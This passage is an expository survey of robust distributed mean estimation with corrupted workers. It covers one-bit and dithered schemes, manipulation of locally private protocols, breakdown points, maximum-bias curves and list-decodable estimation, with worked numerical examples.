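Counting votes gives the same result. With m honest workers the net vote is m, and corrupting a fraction α of them can cut it to m(1 − 2α). K is the first number divided by the second, which is 5 for the five workers.

To see how K enters the error, let V be the total vote divided by m, so that V² is at most 1. After one step the squared distance to the mean is

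(xₜ₊₁ − μ)² = (xₜ − μ)² + 2γₜ(xₜ − μ)V + γₜ²V².

With perfect honest averages, the drift argument gives (xₜ − μ)V ≤ −(1 − 2α)|xₜ − μ|. A wrong honest vote can raise the left side by at most 2|yᵢ − μ|/m, because such a vote occurs only when x is closer to μ than yᵢ is. Let δₜ be a bound on the expected error of an honest average. Taking expectations and rearranging gives

2(1 − 2α) γₜ E|xₜ − μ| ≤ E(xₜ − μ)² − E(xₜ₊₁ − μ)² + γₜ² + 4(1 − α)γₜδₜ.

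Now add up these inequalities over the second half of a run of t steps. The squared distances cancel in pairs, except for the first and last, and contribute at most D², where D is the width of the interval that contains the estimate. With γₜ = 1/√t and δₜ = σ/√t, the terms γₜ² add up to about 0.69 and the terms γₜδₜ to about 0.69σ, however long the run is. The steps themselves add up to about 0.59√t. Dividing gives

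average error ≤ K · [D² + 0.69 + 2.8(1 − α)σ] / (1.17√t).

The bound applies to the average of the estimates over the second half of the run, weighted by step size, not to the last estimate. Averaging also smooths out fluctuations in the estimates. In the published theorem, K multiplies only the D² term, but rearranging the inequality in the proof puts K on every term, as here.

Since the error bound is proportional to K/√t, reaching a given accuracy takes K² times as many steps. The hand calculation for the five workers gave the same factor, 25.

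| Corrupted fraction α | Slowdown K | Factor on the number of steps, K² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| 25% | 2 | 4 |
| 3/11 (three of eleven workers) | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| 40% | 5 | 25 |
| 49% | 50 | 2500 |

A few corrupted workers therefore cost almost nothing, while a fraction just under one half leaves the guarantee formally intact and practically useless.

The bound is loose. For the five workers, with σ = 2 and an estimate that starts at 0 and can be at most 10 from the mean, it guarantees an error below 1 only after nearly 200,000 rounds. By direct calculation, an estimate that moves by the average vote covers the distance in about 660 rounds. Roy and colleagues note that a server with bounds on the constants could choose better-scaled steps. No first-order method can improve on the order 1/√t for non-smooth convex problems of this kind, even without an adversary. Roy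 and colleagues also analyse a fixed γ of 1/√T for a run of known length T. The error then has the same order if β still shrinks, and is larger by a factor of √(ln T) if β is also fixed.

Both versions of the algorithm have the same order. When the server queries one worker per step, the noise part of the bound is about √m times larger, because each worker has supplied only about t/m samples instead of t.

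The one-at-a-time version in the 2026 paper has additional noise because workers receive uneven numbers of queries. At each step the server shrinks all the averages slightly and adds the new sample, multiplied by m, to the average of the worker it queried. With β = 1/t, each average equals m times the sum of that worker's samples, divided by t. This is correct if the worker has received exactly its share of the queries, which rarely happens when workers are chosen at random. With five workers and 100 queries, a worker's share is 20. If the server queries it 24 times and every sample is exactly 10, its average is 12. The noise bound therefore contains μ² as well as σ², so for the same variance, a mean far from zero is harder to estimate. The 2023 update avoids this by changing only the queried worker's average.

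### Why the error vanishes although the corruption doesn't

The server keeps requesting samples from the corrupted workers, so each one has infinitely many chances to mislead it. The estimate still converges exactly to μ, whereas a plain average would stay biased forever.

The difference comes from the bracket around the median. When b is below m/2, the median of the m running averages always lies between two honest ones, and the estimate follows this median. The corrupted workers can choose where in the bracket the estimate goes, and in the five-worker example they can hold it at the lowest honest average. But the honest averages all converge to the same number as data come in, so the bracket narrows and the corrupted workers' influence shrinks toward zero.

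The bracket closes because the honest workers keep drawing fresh data, not because of the voting. If each worker had only 100 samples and the server ran the algorithm on those forever, the honest averages would stop moving and the bracket would stay open. The estimate would converge to the median of a fixed set of numbers, however many workers there were, and would keep that median's error. The same would happen, even with unlimited data, if the honest workers sampled from populations with different means.

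## What if each worker can send only one bit?

The server in the previous method receives every sample as a full number, which typically takes 32 bits. A sensor on a small battery may not have enough energy to send that many. In the extreme case, each of the m workers holds one sample and sends a single bit about it.

### What a plain sign loses

The simplest bit a worker can send is the sign of its sample. When training a model, knowing the direction can be enough, and some methods have workers vote on the sign of each gradient component. Estimating a mean also requires its size, which the sign discards. For example, a population split evenly between −1 and +1 has mean 0, and one split evenly between −1 and +9 has mean 4, but both produce the same distribution of signs.

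If the server knows the shape of the distribution, it can estimate the size of the mean from the bits. Suppose the samples are normal with standard deviation 1 and 84% of the bits are +1. A normal distribution has 84% of its mass above the point one standard deviation below its mean, so that point must be 0 and the mean must be 1. This only works if both +1 and -1 occur often enough. With a mean of 10 or 20, practically every bit is +1, so the bits don't distinguish the two means.

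Abdalla and Chen solve the problem without knowing the distribution's shape by adding a random dither to each sample. The server fixes a range λ in advance, and each worker draws a random number τ uniformly between −1 and 1. A worker with sample x sends the sign of x + λτ, and the server multiplies each bit by λ.

If x = 3 and λ = 13, the sum 3 + 13τ is positive when τ is above −3/13, which happens with probability 8/13. The scaled bit is therefore +13 with probability 8/13 and −13 with probability 5/13, so its average is 13 × 3/13 = 3. For any x between −λ and λ, the bit is +1 with probability (λ + x)/(2λ), and the scaled bit averages to x. If x is 20 and λ is still 13, the sum is positive whatever τ is, so the scaled bit is always 13. On average, the server therefore receives x clipped to the interval from −λ to λ.

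Equivalently, each worker compares its sample with a random threshold between −λ and λ and reports only whether the sample is higher. A larger sample is more likely to exceed the threshold.

### What a false bit costs

The server's estimate is the average of the scaled bits. With s₁, …, sₘ for the bits,

estimate = (λ/m)(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ).

Abdalla and Chen prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

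C · max(σ, λ) · √(log(1/δ)/m) + 2αλ,

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the problem. The theorem requires λ to be large enough that only a share of about log(1/δ)/m of the population lies beyond it on either side. The first term is the sampling error. It contains λ because every scaled bit is either λ or −λ, so the bits vary by about λ even if the samples themselves hardly vary.

The second term is the same limit that applies to any average of values clipped to an interval of half-width λ. One false bit changes the estimate by at most 2λ/m, so b false bits change it by at most 2αλ.

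A corrupted worker can do the same harm by changing its sample as by changing its bit, because each bit depends on only one sample. The estimate stays between −λ and λ, so no number of corrupted workers can push it to infinity. However, they can make it useless long before they are a majority. With d coordinates, a worker can send one dithered bit for each, but the total error that corrupted workers can cause then grows with d.

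The choice of λ is therefore important. Suppose the server knows only that the mean is within 10 of zero and that σ is 1. It might set λ = 13, which leaves three standard deviations of room even if the mean is ±10. If it chose λ = 5 to reduce error and the mean were 8, nearly every sample would clip to 5 and the estimate would be about 5.

With λ = 13, corrupting 5% of the bits can shift the estimate by up to 2αλ = 1.3. An adversary can cause this shift if it sees the bits first and then changes −1s to +1s. If the corrupted workers are a random 5% and the mean is 0, half of them would have sent +1 anyway, so the shift is 0.65. The table compares these shifts with those of the median of full reports, for many workers with normal samples and a mean of 0.

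| Estimator | Shift from a random 5% of workers | Shift if the adversary sees the reports first |
|---|---|---|
| Dithered bits, λ = 13 | 0.65 | 1.3 |
| Dithered bits, λ = 3 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Median of full reports | 0.07 | 0.13 |

So with λ = 13, the corrupted workers do about ten times as much damage as they do to the median. The standard error is also larger, about 13/√m compared with 1/√m for a plain average of full reports, so the server needs 169 times as many workers to get the same precision.

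The server has to know in advance roughly where the mean lies. As Abdalla and Chen point out, m bits have only 2ᵐ possible patterns, too few to distinguish every real number to high precision.

### Locating the mean first

If the server already knew the mean roughly, λ would only have to cover the spread of the samples. The middle row of the table shows the resulting gain. Abdalla and Chen get a rough estimate of the mean by letting a few workers send full numbers.

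1. A small group of m₀ workers sends its samples unquantised.
2. The server sorts them and picks a low one and a high one as the ends of an interval. The midpoint of the interval is a rough estimate of the mean, and half its width, Δ, replaces λ.
3. The server announces the midpoint and Δ. Each remaining worker subtracts the midpoint from its sample, adds the dither Δτ and sends the sign.
4. The estimate is the midpoint plus Δ times the average bit.

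In the simulations, the samples have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 1. A fixed range centered at zero would have to run from about −103 to 103, and 5% of corrupted bits could then shift the estimate by 10.3. If the interval is instead placed around the mean, this error no longer depends on how far the mean is from zero.

The extra communication is small when the number of workers m is very large. The theorem uses m₀ = √m log m full numbers, or about 920 for 10,000 workers. The total is then about 38,500 bits, compared with 10,000 if every worker sends one bit and 320,000 if every worker sends a full number. The simulations use only about √m full numbers, which would bring the total for 10,000 workers to 13,100 bits.

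An adversary with 500 of the 10,000 workers could corrupt all 100 members of the small group if it knew who they were. The server therefore picks the group at random, so that about five of its members are corrupted. It also avoids using the group's smallest and largest numbers as the ends of the interval. Suppose it uses the tenth smallest and the tenth largest of the 100 numbers, and the five corrupted workers send enormous ones. For normal samples with σ = 1, the interval then typically runs from about 1.26 below the mean to about 1.62 above it, so Δ is 1.44. The lopsided interval adds a bias of about 0.03, and corrupted bits can add at most 2 × 0.05 × 1.44 = 0.14. The total of 0.17 is far below 1.3 and close to the median's 0.13.

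The published guarantee is more conservative than this example. It applies only if the server cuts off a share of at least 8α at each end, which is 40% when α is 5%. The remaining interval, from the 40th to the 60th percentile, is so narrow that the estimate is nearly the median, which is harmless for symmetric data but not for skewed data.

Knowing the mean's approximate location also matters when workers have more than one sample. If each worker averages 100 samples before sending its bit, its average has a standard deviation of 0.1. This lets the server reduce λ from 13 to only 10.3 if the mean's location is unknown, but to 0.3 if it is approximately known. With λ = 0.3, corrupting 5% of the bits shifts the estimate by at most 0.03.

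### Questions that depend on earlier answers

The server can also find the mean using only one-bit questions if the scheme is adaptive, meaning that later questions depend on earlier answers. In *One-Bit Distributed Mean Estimation with Unknown Variance*, Kumar and Vatedka (2025) use two rounds when the server knows the shape of the population but not its mean or standard deviation.

In the first round, one group of workers reports whether its samples are below a threshold, and another group does the same for a different threshold. If the population is normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 2, and the thresholds are 0 and 5, about 16% of the first group and 93% of the second answer "below". For a normal distribution, these shares mean that 0 is one standard deviation below the mean and 5 is 1.5 standard deviations above it. The thresholds are therefore 2.5 standard deviations apart. Since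 they are 5 units apart, the standard deviation is 2, and the mean, which is one standard deviation above 0, is also 2.

These coarse estimates are noisy because the groups are small, about 900 workers each out of 10,000. The server announces the coarse mean, and the other 8,200 workers report whether their samples are below it. If 52% of the samples are below it, the true mean is about 0.05 standard deviations below the coarse one, and the server lowers its estimate by that amount.

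For normal samples, the final estimate has a variance of about 1.57σ²/m, the same as the median of full reports. Kumar and Vatedka prove that for some other distributions, no scheme with questions fixed in advance can do as well as theirs. For example, for a bell curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal, any fixed scheme has a variance of at least 2.58σ²/m in the worst case, while their scheme has a variance of 1.10σ²/m. Their bound is too weak to show a gap for the normal distribution.

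*Order-Optimal Sequential 1-Bit Mean Estimation in General Tail Regimes* (Lau and Scarlett, 2026) assumes only that the mean is between −λ and λ and that the spread is at most σ, without requiring a known shape. The server first runs a binary search for the median, asking whether samples exceed a threshold and narrowing the range according to the answers. Because the median is never more than σ from the mean, this leaves an interval at most 8σ wide that contains the mean. The server then divides the area around this interval into regions that double in width and asks about random thresholds within each region.

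The search takes a number of bits proportional to log(λ/σ), so doubling λ adds only a few. Lau and Scarlett prove that if the questions are fixed in advance, the total must grow in proportion to λ/σ, at least when every question is whether a sample lies in some interval. This is because the server has to prepare enough questions for every place the mean might be. Dithered signs belong to this class, since each one compares a sample with a threshold drawn beforehand.

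They also criticise the fixed range of Abdalla and Chen's first method. If the server knows only an upper limit on the variance, rare large samples may contribute a lot to the mean, so estimating it to within r standard deviations requires a range of about σ/r. The number of workers needed then grows like 1/r⁴. For r = 0.1, that is 10,000 times a constant, whereas the adaptive scheme needs about 1/r² = 100 times a constant and a logarithmic factor. They prove that the logarithmic factor is unavoidable with one-bit answers.

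All these figures assume that every worker answers truthfully. Abdalla and Chen remark, without proof, that adaptive schemes don't seem suited to adversarial corruption because they are sensitive to flipped bits. The examples suggest that this is true of some parts of these schemes but not others.

Suppose the two-round scheme has 10,000 workers, 500 of them corrupted. If all 500 are in the group with threshold 0 and answer "below", the share of "below" answers in that group rises from 16% to 62%. The server then estimates a mean of about −1.3 and a standard deviation of about 4.2. The last round can't correct this, because the server uses the wrong standard deviation to convert the share of answers into a distance. The final estimate is about 5.6, 1.8 standard deviations from the true mean of 2. If the same 500 workers are spread evenly over the three groups, the error is only about 0.16,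 or 0.08 standard deviations. Random assignment to groups therefore removes most of the danger, unless the adversary can choose whom to corrupt after learning the groups.

A search that narrows the range step by step has the same weak point, since a few workers decide where everyone else will look. Lau and Scarlett's earlier version, *Sequential 1-bit Mean Estimation with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (2026), also describes a search done in a single step. The server divides the range into equal pieces and labels each with a string of bits from a Gray code, so the labels of neighbouring pieces differ in only one bit. Each worker reports one bit of the label of the piece that contains its sample, and a majority vote settles each bit. If corrupted workers win the vote on the first bit, the server picks the mirror image of the correct piece, and a mean of 700 becomes about −700. If 25 workers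 vote on each bit, an adversary that controls 5% of all workers could easily fill one group by choosing its members, but a random group has a corrupted majority only about 3 times in 100 billion.

Random assignment doesn't protect the later part of Lau and Scarlett's method, in which the server adds up the contributions of the different regions. A worker's claim about its sample shifts the estimate in proportion to the claimed distance from the centre. Almost no honest worker has a sample between 4σ and 8σ from the centre. If 5% of the workers asked about this region are corrupted and answer as if their samples were just under 8σ, they add about 0.05 × 8σ = 0.4σ to the estimate from this region alone. Random assignment would still leave about 5% corrupted workers in every region. The method ends by taking the median of several repetitions of the whole calculation, but this only guards against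 bad luck, because about 5% of the workers in every repetition are corrupted.

### When honest workers flip their own bits

Some honest workers send false bits on purpose, to protect privacy. Suppose a company wants to know what share of its users have a certain illness, but the users don't trust it with their answers. In randomised response, which Warner proposed in 1965, each user's device sends the true answer with a certain probability and the opposite answer otherwise. Nobody can be sure what any one user's true answer was, but the company can still estimate the share.

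Local differential privacy is the general form of this idea. It requires that, for any two values a worker might hold, the probability of any message differs by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε means more privacy. Google and Apple have used it to collect data from users' devices.

Let the true answer be +1 or −1. Randomised response meets the requirement if the device tells the truth with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1). When ε is 1, this is 73%. A worker whose true answer is +1 then sends +1 73% of the time and −1 27% of the time, so its messages average only 0.46. To undo this shrinkage, the server multiplies every bit by

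(e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1),

which is 3.718/1.718, or about 2.16, when ε is 1.

The server has to do this to every bit, including those from corrupted workers that skipped the random flip. The corrupted fraction α can therefore shift the estimate by up to 2α times this factor, as Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019) show in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*. A worker that lies about its illness but lets its device flip the answer as prescribed shifts the estimate less, by at most 2/m on average, because the random flips weaken false answers as much as true ones. The table gives the largest possible shift, on the scale from −1 to 1, when 5% of workers are corrupted and skip the flip.

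| Privacy parameter ε | Chance of a true answer | Scaling factor | Largest shift from 5% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 1.04 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.16 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 4.08 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 52% | 20.0 | 2.0 |

In the last row, the possible shift is as wide as the whole scale, so the estimate is worthless.

Dithered bits lead to the same factor. If all samples lie between −R and R and the range λ is larger than R, a worker sends +1 with a probability between (λ − R)/(2λ) and (λ + R)/(2λ). The bits satisfy the privacy requirement when the ratio of the larger probability to the smaller is at most e^ε, which means λ must be at least R(e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1). For ε = 1, λ must be at least 2.16R, so the bound 2αλ is at least 2.16 times what it would be with λ = R. Each worker must also keep its τ secret.

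A cleverer server can't avoid the problem. Suppose the true answers are half +1 and half −1, so that their mean is 0, and 5% of the workers always send +1. The messages then average 0.05. If instead all workers are honest and their true answers have a mean of 2.16 × 0.05 = 0.108, the messages also average 0.05 when ε is 1. The server can't tell the two cases apart, so it must give the same estimate in both, and that estimate is wrong by at least 0.054 in one of them.

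Cheu and colleagues make this argument exact by including the random variation in the messages. Their theorem covers every private protocol in which each worker sends one message without waiting for the others, because any such protocol for yes-or-no data amounts to randomised response followed by further processing. It holds for at least 931 workers, of which at most one eighth are corrupted. Either the protocol has an error of at least

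(e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1) · (α/2 + √(ln 6/(2m)))

with probability at least 1/78 when everyone is honest, or some attack causes an error that large with at least the same probability. For 10,000 workers, ε = 1 and 5% corrupted, this error is about 0.075. Randomised response has an error of the same order in α, ε and m, so no protocol of this kind can be much more robust.

Corrupted workers can do more damage when each answer is one of k categories, such as a word from a list. *Robust Testing and Estimation under Manipulation Attacks* (Acharya, Sun and Zhang, 2021) studies an adversary that sees the honest messages before choosing its own. If workers send full, unprotected answers, a corrupted fraction α causes an error of order α in the estimated frequencies. If the answers are private, the error is of order α√k/ε. Limiting communication also increases the error, even without privacy. With ℓ-bit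 messages, the error is of order α√(k/2^ℓ), so for 1,024 categories it is about 23 times as large with one-bit messages as with full answers, ignoring constants.

Cheu and colleagues suggest checking that devices carry out the random flips, for example with software that certifies what a device is running, or using cryptographic methods that give privacy with less noise in each message. Checking the flips would reduce a corrupted worker's influence to that of someone who lies about their data, but it can't detect false data.

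## How many corrupted workers can the estimate survive?

With strong privacy noise, a one-bit estimate can become worthless when 5% of the workers are corrupted, although it always stays within fixed limits. The median of full reports stays near the honest reports until corrupted workers make up half of the total, when they can move it anywhere. This fraction is called the median's breakdown point.

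### Counting to the breaking point

Donoho and Huber defined the breakdown point for finite samples in 1983. An adversary takes the m reports that the workers would send if all were honest and replaces b of them with any values it likes. The breakdown point is the smallest fraction b/m that lets it move the estimate arbitrarily far. Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, write this as

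breakdown point = (1/m) · min { b : sup |T(x′) − T(x)| = ∞ },

where T(x) is the estimate from the reports x, and x′ runs over all lists that differ from x in at most b places.

One false report can move the average any distance, so the average has a breakdown point of 1/m. A trimmed mean that drops the g largest and g smallest reports has a breakdown point of (g + 1)/m. In the running example, with g = 3, a fourth corrupted worker that also sends 1000 raises the trimmed mean from 10.12 to 175.1, because trimming removes only three of the four false reports.

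With m workers, the median's breakdown point is ⌊(m + 1)/2⌋/m, which is 6/11 for eleven workers, 8/15 for fifteen and 8/16 for sixteen. The table keeps the eight honest workers of the running example and adds more corrupted ones.

| Corrupted workers | All workers | Where the corrupted workers can put the median |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 9.6 to 10.1 |
| 5 | 13 | 9.4 to 10.3 |
| 7 | 15 | 9.1 to 10.5 |
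| 8 | 16 | Anywhere |

With sixteen workers, the median is the midpoint of the eighth and ninth sorted reports. If all eight corrupted workers send 1000, the eighth report is 10.5 and the ninth is 1000, so the median is about 505.

Some sources define the breakdown point as the largest fraction of corrupted reports that an estimator tolerates, rather than the smallest that breaks it. *Robust statistics* (Loh, 2023) and the lecture notes *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003) both use this definition. Under it, the average has a breakdown point of 0 instead of 1/m, and the median of fifteen reports has one of 7/15 instead of 8/15.

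The lecture notes also prove that the median is the safest position in the sorted list. The j-th smallest of m reports tolerates j − 1 or m − j false ones, whichever is fewer. In the one-bit scheme where a group of 100 among the 10,000 workers sends full numbers, the tenth smallest and tenth largest of these set the interval, so ten corrupted members can stretch it to any width. A single false bit from outside the group can then move the estimate by any amount, so eleven well-placed workers, about 0.1% of the total, are enough. Choosing the group at random stops an attacker from deciding who is in it, but if 10% of all workers are corrupted, the group contains ten or more of them over half the time.

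*Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators* (Huber, 1984) shows that an estimator that places the estimate where the reports' pulls cancel tolerates any fraction of corrupted workers below one half, as long as the pull is symmetric, never decreases with distance and has a finite cap. Huber's 1964 estimator meets these conditions if the server fixes the cap in advance.

If the server computes the cap from the data, it needs a measure of spread that also survives corrupted reports. One choice is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the reports from their median. Dividing it by 0.6745 makes it match the standard deviation for normal data. This gives 0.74 in the running example. With a cap of 1.5 times 0.74, Huber's estimate is 10.26, compared with 258 when the cap came from the ordinary standard deviation. The lecture notes prove that the combined estimator tolerates as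 many false reports as the median.

Rounded reports can make the measure of spread break down. Davies and Gather give a list of eleven numbers in which 1.3 appears five times. Changing one other number to 1.3 makes the median absolute deviation zero, which by convention counts as a breakdown. The estimate of the mean can still survive, because the lecture notes define the estimator as the plain median in that case.

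### Why no estimator passes one half

The average, the trimmed mean and the median all shift along with their data. If every report rises by c, the estimate rises by c too:

T(x₁ + c, …, xₘ + c) = T(x₁, …, xₘ) + c.

This property, translation equivariance, means that the choice of zero point on the measuring scale doesn't affect the result. *Breakdown Points of Affine Equivariant Estimators of Multivariate Location and Covariance Matrices* (Lopuhaä and Rousseeuw, 1991) shows that no estimator with this property can have a breakdown point above ⌊(m + 1)/2⌋/m, which the median achieves.

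The proof uses two clusters. Let m be even, and suppose that replacing half of the reports could move T by at most some fixed distance B.

1. Start from honest reports x and add a large number c to the second half of them. Call the resulting list y. It differs from x in m/2 places, so T(y) is within B of T(x).
2. Subtract c from every report in y. The second half is now back at its original values, and the first half is c too low. This list also differs from x in m/2 places, so its estimate is within B of T(x) as well.
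3. By translation equivariance, the estimate for the list in step 2 is T(y) − c. Both T(y) and T(y) − c are therefore within B of T(x), which is possible only if c is at most 2B.

But the adversary can make c as large as it likes, so no such B exists. When m is odd, the same argument works if the adversary replaces (m + 1)/2 reports. Davies and Gather prove a more general version. They trace the idea to Huber's 1981 textbook and note that Hampel clearly knew it by 1975.

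The server might receive the eight honest reports of the running example, between 9.1 and 10.5, and eight more that are each exactly 990 higher. Either cluster could be honest. An estimate of 505 is wrong by about 495 either way, and an estimate inside one cluster is wrong by about 990 if the other is honest.

The estimate can tolerate at most one half of the workers being corrupted when every worker reports a numerical estimate of the same quantity. The limit can be lower when workers vote on the signs of noisy gradients or when each measures a different combination of unknowns.

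### Estimates that never break down

An estimator that is not translation equivariant can have a breakdown point of one. *Robust estimation via generalized quasi-gradients* (2020) gives the example of a server that always outputs zero. This server is useless, but its breakdown point doesn't reflect that because it measures only how far corrupted workers can move the estimate.

The 2003 lecture notes give a less obvious example, an estimator that returns the smallest absolute value among the reports. As long as one worker is honest, the estimate lies between zero and that worker's absolute value, so it can become arbitrarily large only if every worker is corrupted. However, a single corrupted worker can make the estimate zero by reporting zero.

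The average of dithered bits also belongs in this group, since it can't leave the interval from −λ to λ. But with λ = 13 and samples that have a standard deviation of 1, false bits from a quarter of the workers can shift it by 6.5. Similarly, any server that forces its estimate into a known interval limits the damage only to the width of that interval.

### How far the estimate moves before it breaks

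The maximum-bias curve gives the worst error at every corrupted fraction, not only the fraction at which the error becomes infinite. Croux and Haesbroeck define it in *Maxbias Curves of Robust Location Estimators based on Subranges* for an unlimited number of workers, where random error disappears. A fraction 1 − α of the reports follows the honest distribution F, and the remaining α follows any distribution H the adversary chooses. The maximum bias is the largest distance between the estimate and μ over all choices of H.

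For the median, the worst choice puts all false reports on one side. Suppose that the honest reports are normal with mean μ and standard deviation s = σ/√n, and that the false ones all lie far above μ. The median then sits a distance βs above μ, where the honest reports below it make up half of the total:

(1 − α)Φ(β) = 1/2.

Here Φ(β) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point β standard deviations above its mean. The maximum bias is therefore β = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − α))) in units of s. With 10% corrupted workers, 1/(2 × 0.9) is about 0.556, so the maximum bias is about 0.14s.

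The table compares four estimators under this model. All entries are in standard deviations of an honest report. The "shortest half" is the midpoint of the shortest interval that contains at least half of the reports. The last column assumes that each worker holds one sample and the true mean is zero.

| Corrupted fraction α | Median | Trimmed mean, 25% from each end | Shortest half | Dithered bits, λ = 13 |
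|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 1.3 |
| 25% | 0.43 | 0.55 | 1.37 | 3.3 |
| 40% | 0.97 | Unlimited | 2.35 | 5.2 |
| 49% | 2.06 | Unlimited | 4.40 | 6.4 |

The median and the shortest half both have a breakdown point of one half, but at 10% corruption the shortest half has more than five times the median's bias. The shortest half ignores distant reports completely, so the adversary can bias it more with moderate ones. If the three corrupted workers of the running example send 10.5 each, the shortest interval containing six of the eleven reports runs from 10.1 to 10.5. Its midpoint is 10.3, while the median is 10.1.

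The trimmed mean is nearly as good as the median at 10% corruption, and its bias is still only 0.55 when the corrupted fraction equals the trimmed share of 25%. Above 25%, the adversary can move the estimate without limit. Croux and Haesbroeck point out that a bias curve need not climb steeply before the breakdown point, so a small bias does not show that the breakdown point is far away.

Adding workers at the same α doesn't reduce these biases, but giving each worker more samples does. With σ = 5 and 100 samples per worker, s is 0.5, and the median's maximum bias is 0.22 at 25% corruption and about 1.03 at 49%. A server with many samples per worker can therefore get a usable estimate even when barely more than half the workers are honest.

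The model also assumes that the adversary chooses whom to corrupt without looking at the reports. If the adversary can replace the lowest reports with high ones, the median's bias rises to Φ⁻¹(1/2 + α), which is 0.25, 0.67, 1.28 and 2.33 for the four fractions in the table.

For small α the curve is almost a straight line, with a slope equal to the maximum size of the median's influence function, about 1.25. At 10% the line gives 0.125, close to the true 0.14, but at 40% it gives 0.50, about half of the true value. A textbook page that Loh reproduces credits Huber with a bridge analogy in which the influence function describes the effect of tiny disturbances and the breakdown point is how large a disturbance can be before the bridge collapses.

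### The median has the smallest maximum bias

Huber proved in 1964 that no estimator that shifts along with its data has a smaller maximum bias than the median. The result assumes that the honest reports are normally distributed, the corrupted ones can follow any distribution, and the number of reports grows without limit (Martin and Zamar, 1993, *Efficiency-Constrained Bias-Robust Estimation of Location*).

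The proof is a subtler version of the two-cluster argument. Let the honest reports have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let β be the median's maximum bias. The adversary places all its false reports above β so that the distribution of all reports is symmetric about β. This is possible because honest reports are denser at any distance below β than at the same distance above it. Half of all reports lie below β, so the adversary needs exactly its share α to fill up the other half.

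The reports are now symmetric around β. The adversary could instead have made them symmetric around −β, with the same shape. If shifting every report by some amount shifts the estimate by the same amount, the estimates in these two cases must be 2β apart. The true mean is 0 in both, so at least one estimate is off by β or more. At 25% corruption, the server can receive a list with no visible outliers or lopsidedness whose centre is 0.43 standard deviations from the true mean.

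The argument requires a symmetric distribution with a single peak, but it need not be exactly normal. Chen (1998) proved the result for all such distributions in *A note on bias robustness of the median*, and also proved that it fails without symmetry. The condition roughly holds when each worker averages many samples, because its report is then close to normal, but not when each worker sends a single sample from a skewed population. The result covers only bias, not random error.

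### Counting the workers needed for a given error

A server operator may care more about a finite error, such as half a unit, than an infinite one. The "threshold breakdown point" of Ke and Avella Medina is the smallest fraction of reports that an adversary must change to move the estimate by a chosen distance. As that distance grows without limit, the measure becomes the ordinary breakdown point. The reverse quantity, which they call the sensitivity, is the largest shift that b changed reports can cause.

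Both depend on the actual reports. The table gives the sensitivity when an adversary replaces some of the eight honest reports in the running example. Huber's estimator has a fixed cap of 0.7.

| Reports replaced | Average | Median | Huber's estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | Unlimited | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 2 of 8 | Unlimited | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| 3 of 8 | Unlimited | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| 4 of 8 | Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited |

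The median and Huber's estimator both have a breakdown point of 4/8. However, an adversary must corrupt three reports to shift the median by 0.4 and only two to shift Huber's estimator by the same amount.

Ke and Avella Medina compute such numbers for estimators with a capped pull from the balance of pulls. An adversary who replaces the b smallest reports can raise the estimate by η if the pulls of the unchanged reports at the raised position, plus b times the cap, sum to at least zero. A similar check covers downward shifts.

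One example with real data compares blood pressure in 10 men who took calcium and 11 who took a placebo. With Huber's estimator, the effect isn't significant at the 5% level, but changing one observation is enough to make it significant. Changing one observation isn't enough to reach significance at the stricter 0.1% level. A conclusion can therefore depend on a single value even when the estimator tolerates corruption of nearly half the data.

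This measure is finer than the breakdown point but harder to use in advance, because computing it exactly requires the honest reports, and the server has only a mixture of honest and corrupted ones. The paper shows that the sensitivity approaches a fixed curve as the number of workers grows, and gives a method for calculating confidence intervals. That theory doesn't cover the median, because it requires the pull to change gradually with distance and the sign jumps at zero. The median's sensitivity is still easy to read off the sorted list, as in the table.

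### When most workers are corrupted

Let h = 1 − α be the honest share of workers. If h is a quarter, the corrupted workers can form three clusters as large as the honest one, and the server can't tell which of the four is honest. Zhao and Wan (2023) use this argument in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* to explain why no method can give a single reliable answer. The server can still get useful estimates if it accepts several answers or has some data of its own.

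The first option, list-decodable estimation, returns a short list of candidates, at least one of which is guaranteed to be close to the true mean. For a single number, a simple version requires only the fraction of honest workers and a width w large enough to contain all honest reports. Suppose 24 workers report and eight are honest. The server marks as many intervals of width w as it can, each containing at least eight reports and no two sharing a report, and returns their midpoints. There can be at most three intervals, since each uses up a third of the reports. The honest reports also fit in an interval of width w, so at least one marked interval must overlap it, or the server could have marked another. The midpoint of that marked interval is at most 1.5w from every honest report.

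For the honest reports in the running example, w is 1.4. If the corrupted workers form two groups of eight near 50 and 200, the list is roughly 10, 50 and 200. The median of all 24 reports would be near 50.

Published methods also produce lists of candidates for vectors in many dimensions, where marking intervals doesn't work. According to Zhao and Wan, these lists usually have a length of order 1/h. If the standard deviation of an honest report is at most s in every direction, the best candidate has an error of order s/√h, with an extra logarithmic factor in some methods.

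Part of this error remains even if the server can identify the honest workers. An adversary that chooses which workers to corrupt after seeing their reports can corrupt the 75% with the lowest reports. If the reports are normally distributed, the remaining honest reports average 1.27s above the true mean.

To choose from the list, the server needs information that the adversary can't alter, such as a small trusted dataset. Zhao and Wan cite a result by Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant that a number of clean samples proportional to ln K is enough to choose among K candidates. In the example, one clean sample from a distribution with a standard deviation of 5 almost certainly lies closer to 10 than to 50. False clusters near the true mean are harder to rule out, but picking one causes a smaller error.

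The adversary must not know the server's clean samples. Suppose it knows that their average is 9.5 and controls half of the workers. Zhao and Wan describe how it can replace each of those workers' reports x with its mirror image, 2 × 9.5 − x. The server then sees two clusters at equal distances on either side of 9.5, and its clean data cannot show which one is honest. Its estimate can be no more accurate than one from the clean data alone.

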